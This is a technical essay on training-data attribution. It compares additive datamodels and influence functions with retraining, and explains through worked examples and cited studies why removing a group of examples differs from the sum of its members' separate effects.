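$$R^2_{\text{best}}=1-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{|S|\ge2}\hat f_S^{\,2}=\sum_i S_i.$$

The highest R-squared a linear datamodel can achieve is the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. For the two duplicate documents, this maximum is two thirds when each is missing half the time, but only about 2% when each is missing 1% of the time.

A datamodel's coefficients also differ from influence functions in a predictable way. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, expand the output to second order around the full training set. Write $G_{ij}$ for the second derivative of the output with respect to the weights of examples $i$ and $j$. Their result is

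$$\theta_i\approx I_i-q\sum_j G_{ij}+\frac{1-2p}{2}\,G_{ii}.$$

For the duplicates, $I_i$ is 0 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives the exact coefficient, $\theta_i = q$. As removals become rare, the middle term goes to zero and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect. In a small classification problem that was close to additive, Zhang and colleagues found that the linear datamodel had a correlation of 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining, and influence functions had a correlation of 0.97.

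### Measuring the interactions without fitting a datamodel

Finding the residual by regression means estimating a coefficient for every training example, which may take more retrained models than there are examples. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this by measuring noise stability, which is how far the output persists when part of the training set changes at random. They draw a training set $x$ and make a second one, $x'$, by keeping each example's status with probability $\rho$ and redrawing it otherwise. They train on both sets, multiply the two outputs and average over many such pairs:

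$$h(\rho)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]=B_0+B_1\rho+B_2\rho^2+\dots$$

Here $B_k$ is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of degree $k$. The power of $\rho$ appears because a product of $k$ factors contributes only if all $k$ examples keep their status. If the procedure redraws any of them, that example's factor averages to zero.

At $\rho = 0$ the two training sets are independent, and $h$ equals $B_0$, the squared mean output. At $\rho = 1$ they are identical, and $h$ equals the mean squared output, which is the sum of all the $B_k$. The slope at $\rho = 0$ is $B_1$. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to measurements at a few small values of $\rho$ therefore gives $B_0$ and $B_1$, and subtracting both from $h(1)$ leaves the residual. For the duplicates at $p = ½$, $h(\rho) = (9+2\rho+\rho^2)/16$, so the residual is $12/16 - 9/16 - 2/16 = 1/16$.

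To estimate the residual to within $\epsilon$, the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ training runs, however large the dataset is. Ordinary regression can need on the order of $N/\epsilon^2$ for $N$ examples, though fewer if only a handful of examples matter and the regression exploits that. The method can use fewer runs because it estimates one number instead of $N$ coefficients, so it doesn't show which examples interact. Halving the error takes eight times as many runs.

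### The evidence from image classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues ran the first large experiment on additivity, using linear datamodels to predict the outputs of image classifiers. They retrained 100 models on each of a set of new random halves of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results. The correlation between predicted and measured outputs was above 0.99 across subsets and test images. They wrote that they had very little justification for expecting a linear model to work.

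That correlation pools different test images, however, and models trained on almost any subset get some of these images right by a wide margin. Part of the agreement comes from these stable differences between images, which each datamodel captures in its constant term. The relation also looked linear for three individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted, but the pooled figure doesn't estimate the additive share for any one of them. Their subsets also had a fixed size, which makes the inclusion of any two training images slightly dependent, but with 50,000 images the correlation is about −0.00002, too small to matter for pairs.

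Ilyas and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing images from the full training set, since the datamodels had been fitted only to less complete training sets. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen using several measures of similarity and influence. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite photographs. When they removed 10,240 images, about a fifth of CIFAR-10, the predictions became noisier but the correlation remained high.

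Saunshi and colleagues suggest a reason for this success. Two large training sets that share many examples should produce models that behave similarly on a test image. If so, $h(\rho)$ is close to its maximum even for small $\rho$, and this limits the weight of the higher-degree terms:

$$\frac{\sum_{|S|\ge2}\hat f_S^{\,2}}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}\le\frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They call the left side the normalized residual and estimated it for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their full training set had 10,000 images, and each model trained on about half of them. For each of three values of $\rho$, they trained 12,000 models, using 600 pairs of training sets and ten seeds per set. Almost half of the test images had a normalized residual below 0.1. The fit was worse for images near the decision boundary, where the models were on average neither confidently right nor confidently wrong. The estimates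 were still somewhat noisy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the test images' residuals under two choices of $\rho$.

These figures are weaker evidence of additivity than they appear, because the normalized residual divides by the mean squared output instead of the variance. A nearly constant output can therefore have a very small normalized residual even if all of its variation comes from interactions. If the output for a test image has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, its mean squared output is 10, so the normalized residual cannot exceed 0.1 even if the additive share is zero. The duplicates at $p = ½$ would also pass, with a normalized residual of 1⁄12, although interactions account for a third of their variance.

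The same choice of denominator affects the comparison between images. Near the decision boundary, the mean output is close to zero, so the denominator is almost equal to the variance. For confident images, the squared mean makes it larger than the variance. The worse fit near the boundary may therefore come partly or entirely from the normalization. Dividing by $h(1)-B_0$ instead would give $1-R^2_{\text{best}}$, and the procedure already estimates both $h(1)$ and $B_0$.

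### Ten documents and a threshold

Saunshi and colleagues also construct a case in which additivity fails badly, based on earlier findings that a model may classify an unusual test example correctly only if it has seen enough closely related examples in training. In a small version, ten related documents teach a behavior, which appears only if more than half of them are in the training set. Starting from the full set, removing any one document, or even any four, has no effect, but removing a fifth ends the behavior.

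With random training sets, a document matters only when exactly five of the other nine are present. At $p = 0.9$ this has probability

$$\binom{9}{5}(0.9)^5(0.1)^4\approx0.0074,$$

which is also the document's coefficient in the best linear datamodel. The ten coefficients sum to 0.074. Removing all ten documents lowers the probability of the behavior from 0.998 to 0, a change more than thirteen times as large.

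| Probability p that a document is present | Average effect of one document | Sum over ten documents | Average effect of removing all ten | Best R-squared of a linear datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 2.46 | 0.377 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.251 | 2.51 | 0.633 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.117 | 1.17 | 0.922 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.0074 | 0.074 | 0.998 | 0.03 |

At $p = 0.5$ the datamodel explains most of the variance but overstates the effect of removing the group. The sum is 2.46, but a probability can change by at most 1. At $p = 0.75$ the sum is close to the true effect only by coincidence, since the datamodel explains only about a third of the variance. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that a function could behave very differently at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, but doubt that trained networks do. This example barely changes between those two values, but its additive share is close to zero by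 $p = 0.9$.

At $p = 0.9$, the average effect grows quickly with the number of documents removed. Removing one document from a random training set lowers the probability of the behavior by 0.007 on average, since the document is sometimes already missing. Removing two lowers it by 0.036, three by 0.15, four by 0.47 and five by 0.998. Saunshi and colleagues state that this growth is at least exponential in the size of the group, but their proof uses approximations for small fractions of the group. For all ten documents, their bound would require the probability to change by more than 10,000, so it cannot hold for large groups.

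Another of their results shows that a datamodel's average error for removing a group of $k$ examples is at most $q^{-k/2}$ times the square root of the residual. This limit is loose because $q^k$ is the probability that a random training set lacks the whole group. At $p = 0.9$, only one random training set in ten billion lacks all ten documents. Least squares weights each training set by its probability, so a large error on a very rare one adds almost nothing to the residual.

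### Probability or log-odds

The threshold example measures whether the behavior appears. In a softer version, also from Saunshi and colleagues, the probability $P$ of the behavior rises along an S-shaped curve as the number of related documents grows, from close to 0 when there are few to close to 1 when there are many. The log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, are exactly linear in the number of related documents.

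For example, let the log-odds be $2k-11$ when $k$ of the ten documents are present. With all ten, the log-odds are 9 and the probability is 0.9999. Removing one document lowers the log-odds by 2 but the probability by only 0.0008, because the curve is nearly flat there. The ten separate drops in probability add up to 0.008, but removing all ten documents together lowers the probability by more than 0.999. In log-odds, the separate effects add up to −20, which is also the joint effect.

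Ilyas and colleagues measured a closely related quantity, the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. Unlike a probability, the margin keeps growing as the model becomes more confident. They decided against measuring correctness partly because their models were either all right or all wrong on more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, which left no variation to explain on those images. They also retrained models on a fixed subset and checked which outputs had the bell-shaped distribution that suits least squares, and only the margin did. Their success with linear datamodels is therefore evidence that margins are close to additive, but much weaker evidence about accuracy.

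If a function of the training set becomes additive after an increasing transformation, additive scores can still rank training sets correctly. For example, if the log-odds are additive, their scores put training sets in the same order as the probability does, so they would have an LDS of 1 for both. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) uses this property to study Data Shapley, which scores an example by its average contribution to subsets of the other data. For functions of this kind, choosing the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores gives the best training set of any given size. But *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that real measures such as validation accuracy may not have this structure.

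The log-odds of a yes-or-no behavior can be hard to estimate from sampled responses. A single response shows only whether the behavior appeared, which gives an estimated probability of 0 or 1, and the log-odds of both are infinite. Sampling more responses helps only up to a point, since a behavior with probability 0.9999 will usually appear in all of 1,000 samples. If the behavior is a particular response, an analyst with access to the model's output probabilities can compute its log-odds directly, add the predicted changes in log-odds, and convert the total to a probability. This works only if the log-odds are close to additive, which the S-shaped example assumes and retraining would have to confirm.

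### Behaviors that need several facts

Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation. Suppose a behavior requires one fact from document A1 or its copy A2, and another fact from B1 or its copy B2. Training on A1 and B1, or on A2 and B2, produces the behavior, while training on A1 and A2, or on B1 and B2, does not. No additive score, on any scale, can rank both successful pairs above both unsuccessful ones, because the two successful pairs together contain the same four documents as the two unsuccessful pairs, so their total scores must be equal.

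A behavior that needs several facts, each available from several sources, can involve interactions among all of the sources. A formula that lists every interaction separately would be enormous, but the same function can be written as a short product with one factor for each required fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studies datamodels that use compact products of this kind.

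Heidari and colleagues tested datamodels with and without interactions on small language models. They trained the models from scratch on questions that chain three arithmetic steps, with several groups of training data teaching the same step, and retrained on 1,024 subsets of the 24 groups. The linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.67 on new subsets. Adding interactions between pairs of groups lowered the error to 0.35, and the best tensor network datamodel lowered it to 0.07. They designed this task to contain strong interactions, so we can't infer an additive fit's usual error from this result.

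The difference was smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on invented associations between sports and music. The linear datamodel had an R-squared of 0.58 on new subsets, compared with 0.67 for one tensor network and 0.73 for an average of several. Some of the linear datamodel's error comes from fitting it with limited data, so the additive share may be somewhat higher than 0.58. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, the improvement in attribution scores was slight, and simpler methods did better when they varied the number of retrained models.

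Ordinary image data contain some interactions too. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted nonlinear datamodels to CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that some very similar training images were redundant with one another and that some images from different classes had a joint effect.

The training method may affect how well a linear datamodel fits as much as the task does. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on modular arithmetic and compared linear datamodels with kernel ones, which predict the output of a model trained on one subset of the data from the outputs of models trained on similar subsets. The kernel version raised the LDS from 0.18 to 0.30 for addition and from 0.44 to 0.52 for a quadratic formula. They fitted both to only 40 subsets of 25 data groups, so some of the linear model's error probably reflects scarce data. In another test on the quadratic formula, the linear datamodel's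 LDS fell to 0.01 as ordinary training continued and the loss became more sharply curved. The LDS stayed roughly constant with two training methods that keep the curvature low.

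## Why does removing a group differ from the sum of removing its members?

Retraining on random subsets can show how strongly training examples interact, but not why. The reason is easiest to see in a convex model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Its training loss has a single minimum, so retraining on the same data always gives the same parameters, and the influence formula gives the exact derivative. Any error in the additive prediction must then come from extrapolating that derivative to a complete removal.

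### How removal changes the curvature

Koh and colleagues explain the error with an estimate that lies between the influence function and full retraining. Write $H$ for the Hessian of the whole training objective, here a sum over the examples plus the penalty instead of the mean used earlier. Write $H_S$ for the part of $H$ that comes from group $S$, and $g_S$ for the sum of the group's gradients. At the minimum, the group's pull on the parameters exactly balances the pull of everything else. Deleting the group upsets this balance, and there are two simple estimates of how far the parameters then move:

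$$\delta_{\text{inf}}=H^{-1}g_S,\qquad \delta_{\text{Newton}}=(H-H_S)^{-1}g_S.$$

The influence estimate uses the curvature of the full training loss, including the part contributed by the removed examples. The Newton estimate subtracts that part. With less curvature, the same gradient moves the parameters farther. Statisticians have used deletion estimates of this kind for logistic regression since *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981), which computes them from quantities that fitting the model already produces. The Newton estimate needs a new matrix inverse for every group, and it is not additive.

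If $\hat\Delta$ denotes an estimate of the removal effect, the error of the influence estimate splits into two parts:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta_{\text{inf}}=(\Delta-\hat\Delta_{\text{Newton}})+(\hat\Delta_{\text{Newton}}-\hat\Delta_{\text{inf}}).$$

The Newton estimate has an error because the curvature changes as the parameters move. This error is zero for a squared-error loss and a linear target, since the curvature of that loss is constant. The influence estimate differs from the Newton estimate because it does not remove the training-loss curvature $H_S$, and because it follows a tangent to the target $\phi$ instead of evaluating $\phi$ at the new parameters. If the target is a linear model's raw score on a test example, it has no curvature, so only $H_S$ contributes to the gap between the estimates.

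On most of Koh and colleagues' datasets, the Newton estimate was close to the result of retraining even where the influence estimate was far off. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explained this for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ normally distributed features. They assume that $d$ and the number of removed examples, $k$, are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For random groups, the gap between the two estimates exceeds the Newton error by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d/k}+\sqrt{k/d}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a hundred times as many features as removed examples, the factor is about ten. For the worst possible group, the Newton estimate's guaranteed advantage disappears once $k$ exceeds $d$.

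The Newton estimate can also be inaccurate. Suppose nine identical examples have the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, with a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$. Training gives θ = 3.28, and removing eight of the examples lowers it by 1.64. The influence estimate of the drop is 0.70 and the Newton estimate is 2.16, which is too large because the remaining example's curvature rises as θ falls. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that a single Newton step is not accurate enough for its purpose, even for removing one example.

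### Copies of one example

For identical copies, the difference between the estimates reduces to a single number. Take a linear model and a group of $k$ copies of an example with features $x$. Each copy's gradient is a multiple of $x$, and each adds $\beta xx^\top$ to the Hessian, where $\beta$ is the second derivative of its loss with respect to the raw score. The leverage of one copy is

$$h=\beta\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

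It measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from that copy. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of this simple form, gives

$$(H-k\beta xx^\top)^{-1}x=\frac{H^{-1}x}{1-kh},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{\delta_{\text{inf}}}{1-kh}.$$

The nine-copy model from the first section has $h=0.1$. Its objective has a total curvature of 20, with 2 from each copy and 2 from the penalty. Its loss is quadratic, so the Newton estimate is exact.

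| Copies removed | Drop predicted by influence | Sum of the separate drops | True joint drop | Factor 1/(1 − kh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.100 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.233 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10.0 |

The factor of ten for all nine copies combines two errors. For a single copy, the influence function understates the removal effect by a factor of 1.11, because the output changes nonlinearly as that copy's weight falls to zero. The remaining factor of 9 comes from interaction between the copies. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression, removing $k$ copies has $k(1-h)/(1-kh)$ times the effect of removing one, or 81 times here. Retraining without each copy in turn would correct only the factor of 1.11.

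The factor also equals $1+kh+(kh)^2+\dots$, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term, 1. In linear regression, a second-order estimate such as the one in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) also keeps $kh$, but for the nine copies this gives a factor of 1.9, while the true factor is 10.

Most examples in a large dataset have low leverage. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters and 100,000 examples the average is 0.001. The correction for nine copies of an average example is then less than 1%. It becomes large when a group supplies most of the data in some direction, such as the only emails that contain a certain word.

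### Five datasets, 1,700 groups each

Koh and colleagues tested the additive prediction with logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples. The tasks were to predict hospital readmissions, detect spam, tell dogs from fish, recognize handwritten digits and find sentences that say a chemical causes a disease. They built 1,700 groups per dataset (somewhat fewer for the digits), each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data.

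Koh and colleagues chose most of the groups to make the approximation fail. Some groups shared a feature value, others formed clusters in their features or gradients, and others consisted of examples with large positive or large negative influence on the same test example. They chose the rest at random. After retraining without each group, they measured the raw score and the loss on a test example, and the loss on the removed examples.

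The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions often had large errors in magnitude. They usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. Group size may explain some of the agreement, especially for the loss on the removed examples, which tends to grow with the size of the group. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by including small groups with high average influence.

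Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. The rank correlation was 1, to the precision reported, when each group contained the examples labeled by one automatic rule, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when each group contained the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker. But other groups can give much worse results. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built groups of highly similar examples for six combinations of dataset and model, including some with neural networks. The rank correlation for ordinary influence functions ranged from strong to nearly zero.

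### Why the ranking usually survives

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the predictions ranked groups so well while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer an explanation based on leverage. They divide each example's influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, and add the results. The divisor is always below 1, so plain influence functions, which omit it, give estimates that are too small. If most examples have similar leverage, the estimates are all too small by about the same factor, which leaves the ranking intact.

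The experiments used logistic regressions for images, text and sound, and removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The rescaled scores mostly matched the effects measured by retraining, while plain influence usually underestimated them. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, groups chosen in different ways needed very different correction factors, so plain influence ranked their effects in the wrong order. The rescaled scores still predicted those effects accurately.

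The rescaled scores are also additive, so they contain no interactions. Their success implies that much of the error in these tests came from individual examples' leverage rather than from how the examples combined. This is plausible for data with many features. The dog and fish images, for example, had 2,048 features but only 1,800 training examples, so a single image could have high leverage while overlapping little with any other. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's analysis of random data, an example's own leverage is on the order of $d/n$, while its overlap with another example is only on the order of $\sqrt d/n$. Copies overlap completely, so rescaling barely helps in the nine-copy model.

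### When the ranking or the sign is wrong

Unequal leverage can reverse the ranking of groups by effect. Suppose a second group, also made of copies of one example, has a predicted drop of 0.20 and a total leverage $kh$ of 0.1. Its true drop is 0.22, while the nine copies have a true drop of 0.90 despite a predicted drop of only 0.09. Koh and colleagues constructed a dataset of this kind by placing repeated examples on two perpendicular axes, which let them control the correction factor separately on each axis. Groups with low predicted influence did not necessarily have small actual effects.

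The additive prediction can also have the wrong sign, even when the examples do not interact. Suppose influence estimates predict that removing example A will raise the output by 0.01 and removing example B will lower it by 0.02, for a total change of −0.01. A has a leverage of 0.9, B has a leverage of 0.1, and the two do not overlap. With a squared-error loss, removing A actually raises the output by 0.100 and removing B lowers it by 0.022, so removing both raises it by 0.078.

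More generally, removing a group can move the parameters farther than the influence estimate predicts, and in a different direction. One can then choose a test example whose score depends on that difference. Koh and colleagues did this with 120 random points in 60 dimensions. They selected the 120 pairs for which the influence and Newton estimates of the parameter change differed most in direction, then solved for a test example that made the two estimates of its score change nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, these estimates had opposite signs. Because they searched for this case deliberately, it shows that the ranking can fail but not how often.

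### Redundancy and complementarity

Two examples can interact in two basic ways. If they are redundant, each can replace the other, so removing one has little effect, and removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. If they are complementary, each depends on the other, so removing either one already causes much of the joint effect, and removing both has a smaller effect than the sum. In the earlier password examples, the duplicates are redundant and the two halves are complementary.

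| | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects of removing each from the full set | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |
| Joint effect of removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Separate effects of adding each when neither is present | +1 and +1 | 0 and 0 |
| Joint effect of adding both | +1 | +1 |
| Interaction, whether removing or adding | −1 | +1 |

In linear regression, two examples interact only if their features overlap, as measured by the cross-leverage $c=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$, with $H$ scaled so that $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage of example $i$. If $c$ is zero, the effects of removing the two examples add exactly. Two examples with low leverage cannot have a high cross-leverage, which is why *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) links failures of additive predictions to high-leverage data.

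Hu and colleagues give a formula for removing any pair. It simplifies if both examples have leverage $h$ and the model's errors on them are equally large. The joint effect is then the sum of the separate effects multiplied by

$$\frac{1-h}{1-h-c}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{1-h}{1-h+c},$$

with the minus sign in front of $c$ if the two errors have the same sign and the plus sign if they have opposite signs. With $h=0.4$ and $c=0.3$, the factors are 2 and 0.67. So the same overlap between features can make a pair redundant or complementary, depending on the labels. Hu and colleagues also describe a stronger form of complementarity, in which removing two examples has less effect than removing only one of them.

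Plain influence underestimates the joint effect even for the complementary pair, because it also underestimates the effect of removing each member alone. The joint effect is $1/(1-h+c)$, or 1.11, times the influence estimate. Adding up the effects measured by retraining without each member can therefore overestimate a group's effect, while adding up influence estimates for the same group underestimates it.

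A similar pattern appears in classification when the target is a loss. Heo and colleagues show that in logistic regression, similar examples tend to be redundant if they come from the same class and complementary if they come from different classes. This happens because the curved part of the loss grows with the square of the parameter movement. If two examples each move the parameters by 1 unit in the same direction, removing both contributes $2^2=4$ units of curvature error, compared with $1+1=2$ for the separate removals. If they move the parameters in opposite directions, the joint contribution is 0. Heo and colleagues averaged this term over pairs of image classes and found that it was lowest for visually similar images from different classes and highest for images from the same class.

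### Which way the error goes

Because redundant data has diminishing returns, influence overestimates the effect of adding more of it, though it underestimates the effect of removing it. The actual effect of adding $k$ more copies is the influence estimate divided by $1+kh$, instead of $1-kh$ as for removal. If the nine-copy model gains another nine copies, the predicted increase is 0.09, but the output rises only from 0.900 to 0.947. Koh and colleagues note the same reversal for groups in general.

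The interaction has the same value whether the examples are added or removed, as in the password example, but the main effect changes sign. For duplicates, an interaction of −1 makes the effect of removal more negative and offsets part of the gain from addition. Complementary examples have the opposite problem, since the sum of their separate effects overstates the effect of removing them together and understates the effect of adding them together.

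The curvature of the target can also change the direction of the error. Test loss in logistic regression is convex, so its curvature adds to the loss whichever way the parameters move. When removing useful data raises the loss, the missing curvature $H_S$ and the target's curvature usually both make the prediction too small. When removing harmful data lowers the loss, the missing $H_S$ tends to make the parameters move farther than predicted, but the target's curvature limits the improvement. The prediction can then be too large or too small, which accounts for the exception in Koh and colleagues' experiment.

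Heo and colleagues add the target's curvature to the influence estimate, which improved its rank correlation with retraining in all six of their tests, by up to 0.67. But their correction doesn't account for the missing $H_S$. In the nine-copy model, the target is θ itself, which has no curvature, so the correction would be zero.

When the target saturates, the additive prediction can be too small or too large, depending on where the target starts. In the earlier log-odds example, the probability started close to 1 and the prediction was far too small. If the probability starts at 0.5, where the slope is steepest, the prediction can be far too large. Suppose that removing each of ten examples lowers the log-odds by 1, and that these effects add in the log-odds. The additive prediction for removing all ten is a drop in probability of 2.5, but the probability can fall by at most 0.5.

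### The role of regularization

A stronger penalty contributes more of the total curvature, so removing data changes the curvature less. If the penalty in the nine-copy model is $\rho\theta^2$, the correction factor for removing all nine copies is $1+9/\rho$. It falls from 10 at $\rho=1$ to 2 at $\rho=9$ and 1.1 at $\rho=90$. Koh and colleagues prove more generally that, for copies of one example, the Newton estimate is between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times the influence estimate. Here $\lambda$ is the curvature of the penalty and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the unpenalized training loss in any direction. In their experiments, the rank correlation generally rose with the penalty.

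That bound does not explain the good results at ordinary settings, where the penalty is weak and the bound allows a very wide range of factors. Older bounds on the error of the Newton estimate have a similar problem because they depend on $1/\lambda^3$. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that with a penalty suited to prediction, such a bound grows with the size of the dataset, even though the actual error shrinks. Their own analysis needs enough curvature only near the Newton estimate, not at every setting of the parameters.

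A stronger penalty also changes the model's predictions. If an analyst retrains with a larger $\lambda$ to get reliable scores, the scores describe how the new model depends on its data, and the original model may depend on its data differently.

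## Do influence methods fail in neural networks because of linearity or because the derivative is wrong?

In a convex model, the influence formula's predictions can be wrong only because of extrapolation. In a neural network, the derivative may also be wrong, or the score may measure something other than the effect of removing training data. The early experiments measured all three kinds of error together.

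### The case that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the effects measured by retraining, on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. The estimated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 when they trained this network with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

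On a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation for a network with 2,600 parameters ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. On the full dataset, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, weight decay raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.69 for one network but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 for another.

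The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues picked two test images, removed 50 high-scoring training images one at a time, and trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. But the measured effects were unreliable too. Two more epochs on the full dataset lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggested measuring the effects of groups of images instead.

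Basu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the first-order approximation, because the predicted parameter changes were far from the measured ones when they trained without weight decay. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because they also added damping of 0.001 to make that network's Hessian invertible, and they measured the true effect by training for another 7,500 steps from the final parameters.

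Suppose the training loss is flat in some direction because the removed example's slope $g$ exactly cancels the slope of the other examples. After the removal, $T$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ move the parameter by $\eta T g$. The damped influence formula predicts a movement of $g/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. With $\eta = 0.01$, $T = 7{,}500$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, retraining moves the parameter by $75g$, while the formula predicts $1{,}000g$. The prediction is about 13 times too large, even though the loss has no curvature in this direction.

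### A different question

Bae and colleagues (2022) measured each part of this mismatch separately by changing the retraining objective in stages until it matched what an influence estimate computes. They dealt with the three gaps first and linearized the problem last.

The stage just before linearization is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had converged, and let $y_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on training example $i$. For the removal of example $z$, the PBRF is the solution of

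$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes in the network's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the loss at the old output, minus the change predicted by a linear approximation at the old output. For the squared error $(y-t)^2$ it reduces to $(y_i(\theta)-y_i(\theta^s))^2$, which does not depend on the true label $t$. The second term favors a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, the trained parameters would already be optimal, so training further on the other two terms would not change them.

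The PBRF describes how the current model would change if someone made it forget one example while keeping its other predictions as steady as possible. Influence estimates matched this quantity well but matched retraining poorly. The table gives Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and three measured changes in test loss for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
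|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per network, so the signs and sizes in the two retraining columns mean little, but the contrast with the PBRF is too large to be due to chance. In most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at most a tenth the size of the other parts of the mismatch.

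They also found that linearization error falls as a network gets wider. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence estimates were worse for Basu and colleagues' wider networks because those networks were less linear, although the two groups used different datasets and very different widths.

Still, the linearization error is small partly because of how the PBRF is defined. The PBRF keeps both the outputs and the parameters near their old values, where a first-order approximation should work. Deleting one example is also the smallest possible removal, and the error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more of the data.

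### Does influence fade during training?

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, reached a conclusion less favorable to linear methods. They examined five assumptions:

1. The loss is convex, so each weighting of the data has a single solution.
2. The Hessian has a usable inverse.
3. The path that training takes doesn't matter.
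4. If a method does follow the path, as TracIn does, the contributions of separate steps simply add up.
5. The final parameters respond in proportion to a small change in an example's weight.

They argue that the first four can be repaired. Convexity is unnecessary for small changes, because a point where the gradient is zero moves smoothly with the weights as long as the Hessian is invertible there. If the Hessian isn't invertible, one can work only in the directions where the curvature is strong. Ordinary regularization is too weak to fix the problem. In their ResNet, the regularization strength was about 0.0001, while the most negative curvature was about −5.

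The repair for the third and fourth assumptions is to follow the derivative through training. Let $d_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after $t$ steps with respect to the weight of example $z$. For gradient descent,

$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,d_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where the last term appears only at steps that use the example. TracIn keeps the last term and drops $H_t d_t$, which describes how a change made early in training alters every later step.

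Schioppa and colleagues see a real limit in the fifth assumption. In a direction with curvature −5, training with a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies any difference between two runs by 1.05 per step, or by about 130 over 100 steps. They compared training runs that had slightly different data weights but the same batch order. For both the language model BERT and a ResNet, the parameters moved apart exponentially. Influence scores predicted the changes in BERT's test loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict only the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, so testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

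This argument has two gaps. Exponential divergence means that the derivative is large, not that the response is nonlinear. If every training step were a linear function of the parameters and the weights, two runs could diverge exponentially and the first-order prediction would still be exact. Divergence makes any curvature matter sooner, so it shortens the range over which the derivative is useful. The experiment can't show how short that range is, because the scores were computed at the starting checkpoint and left out the $H_t d_t$ terms from later steps. Their predictive power may have faded because they were the wrong derivative for a longer run.

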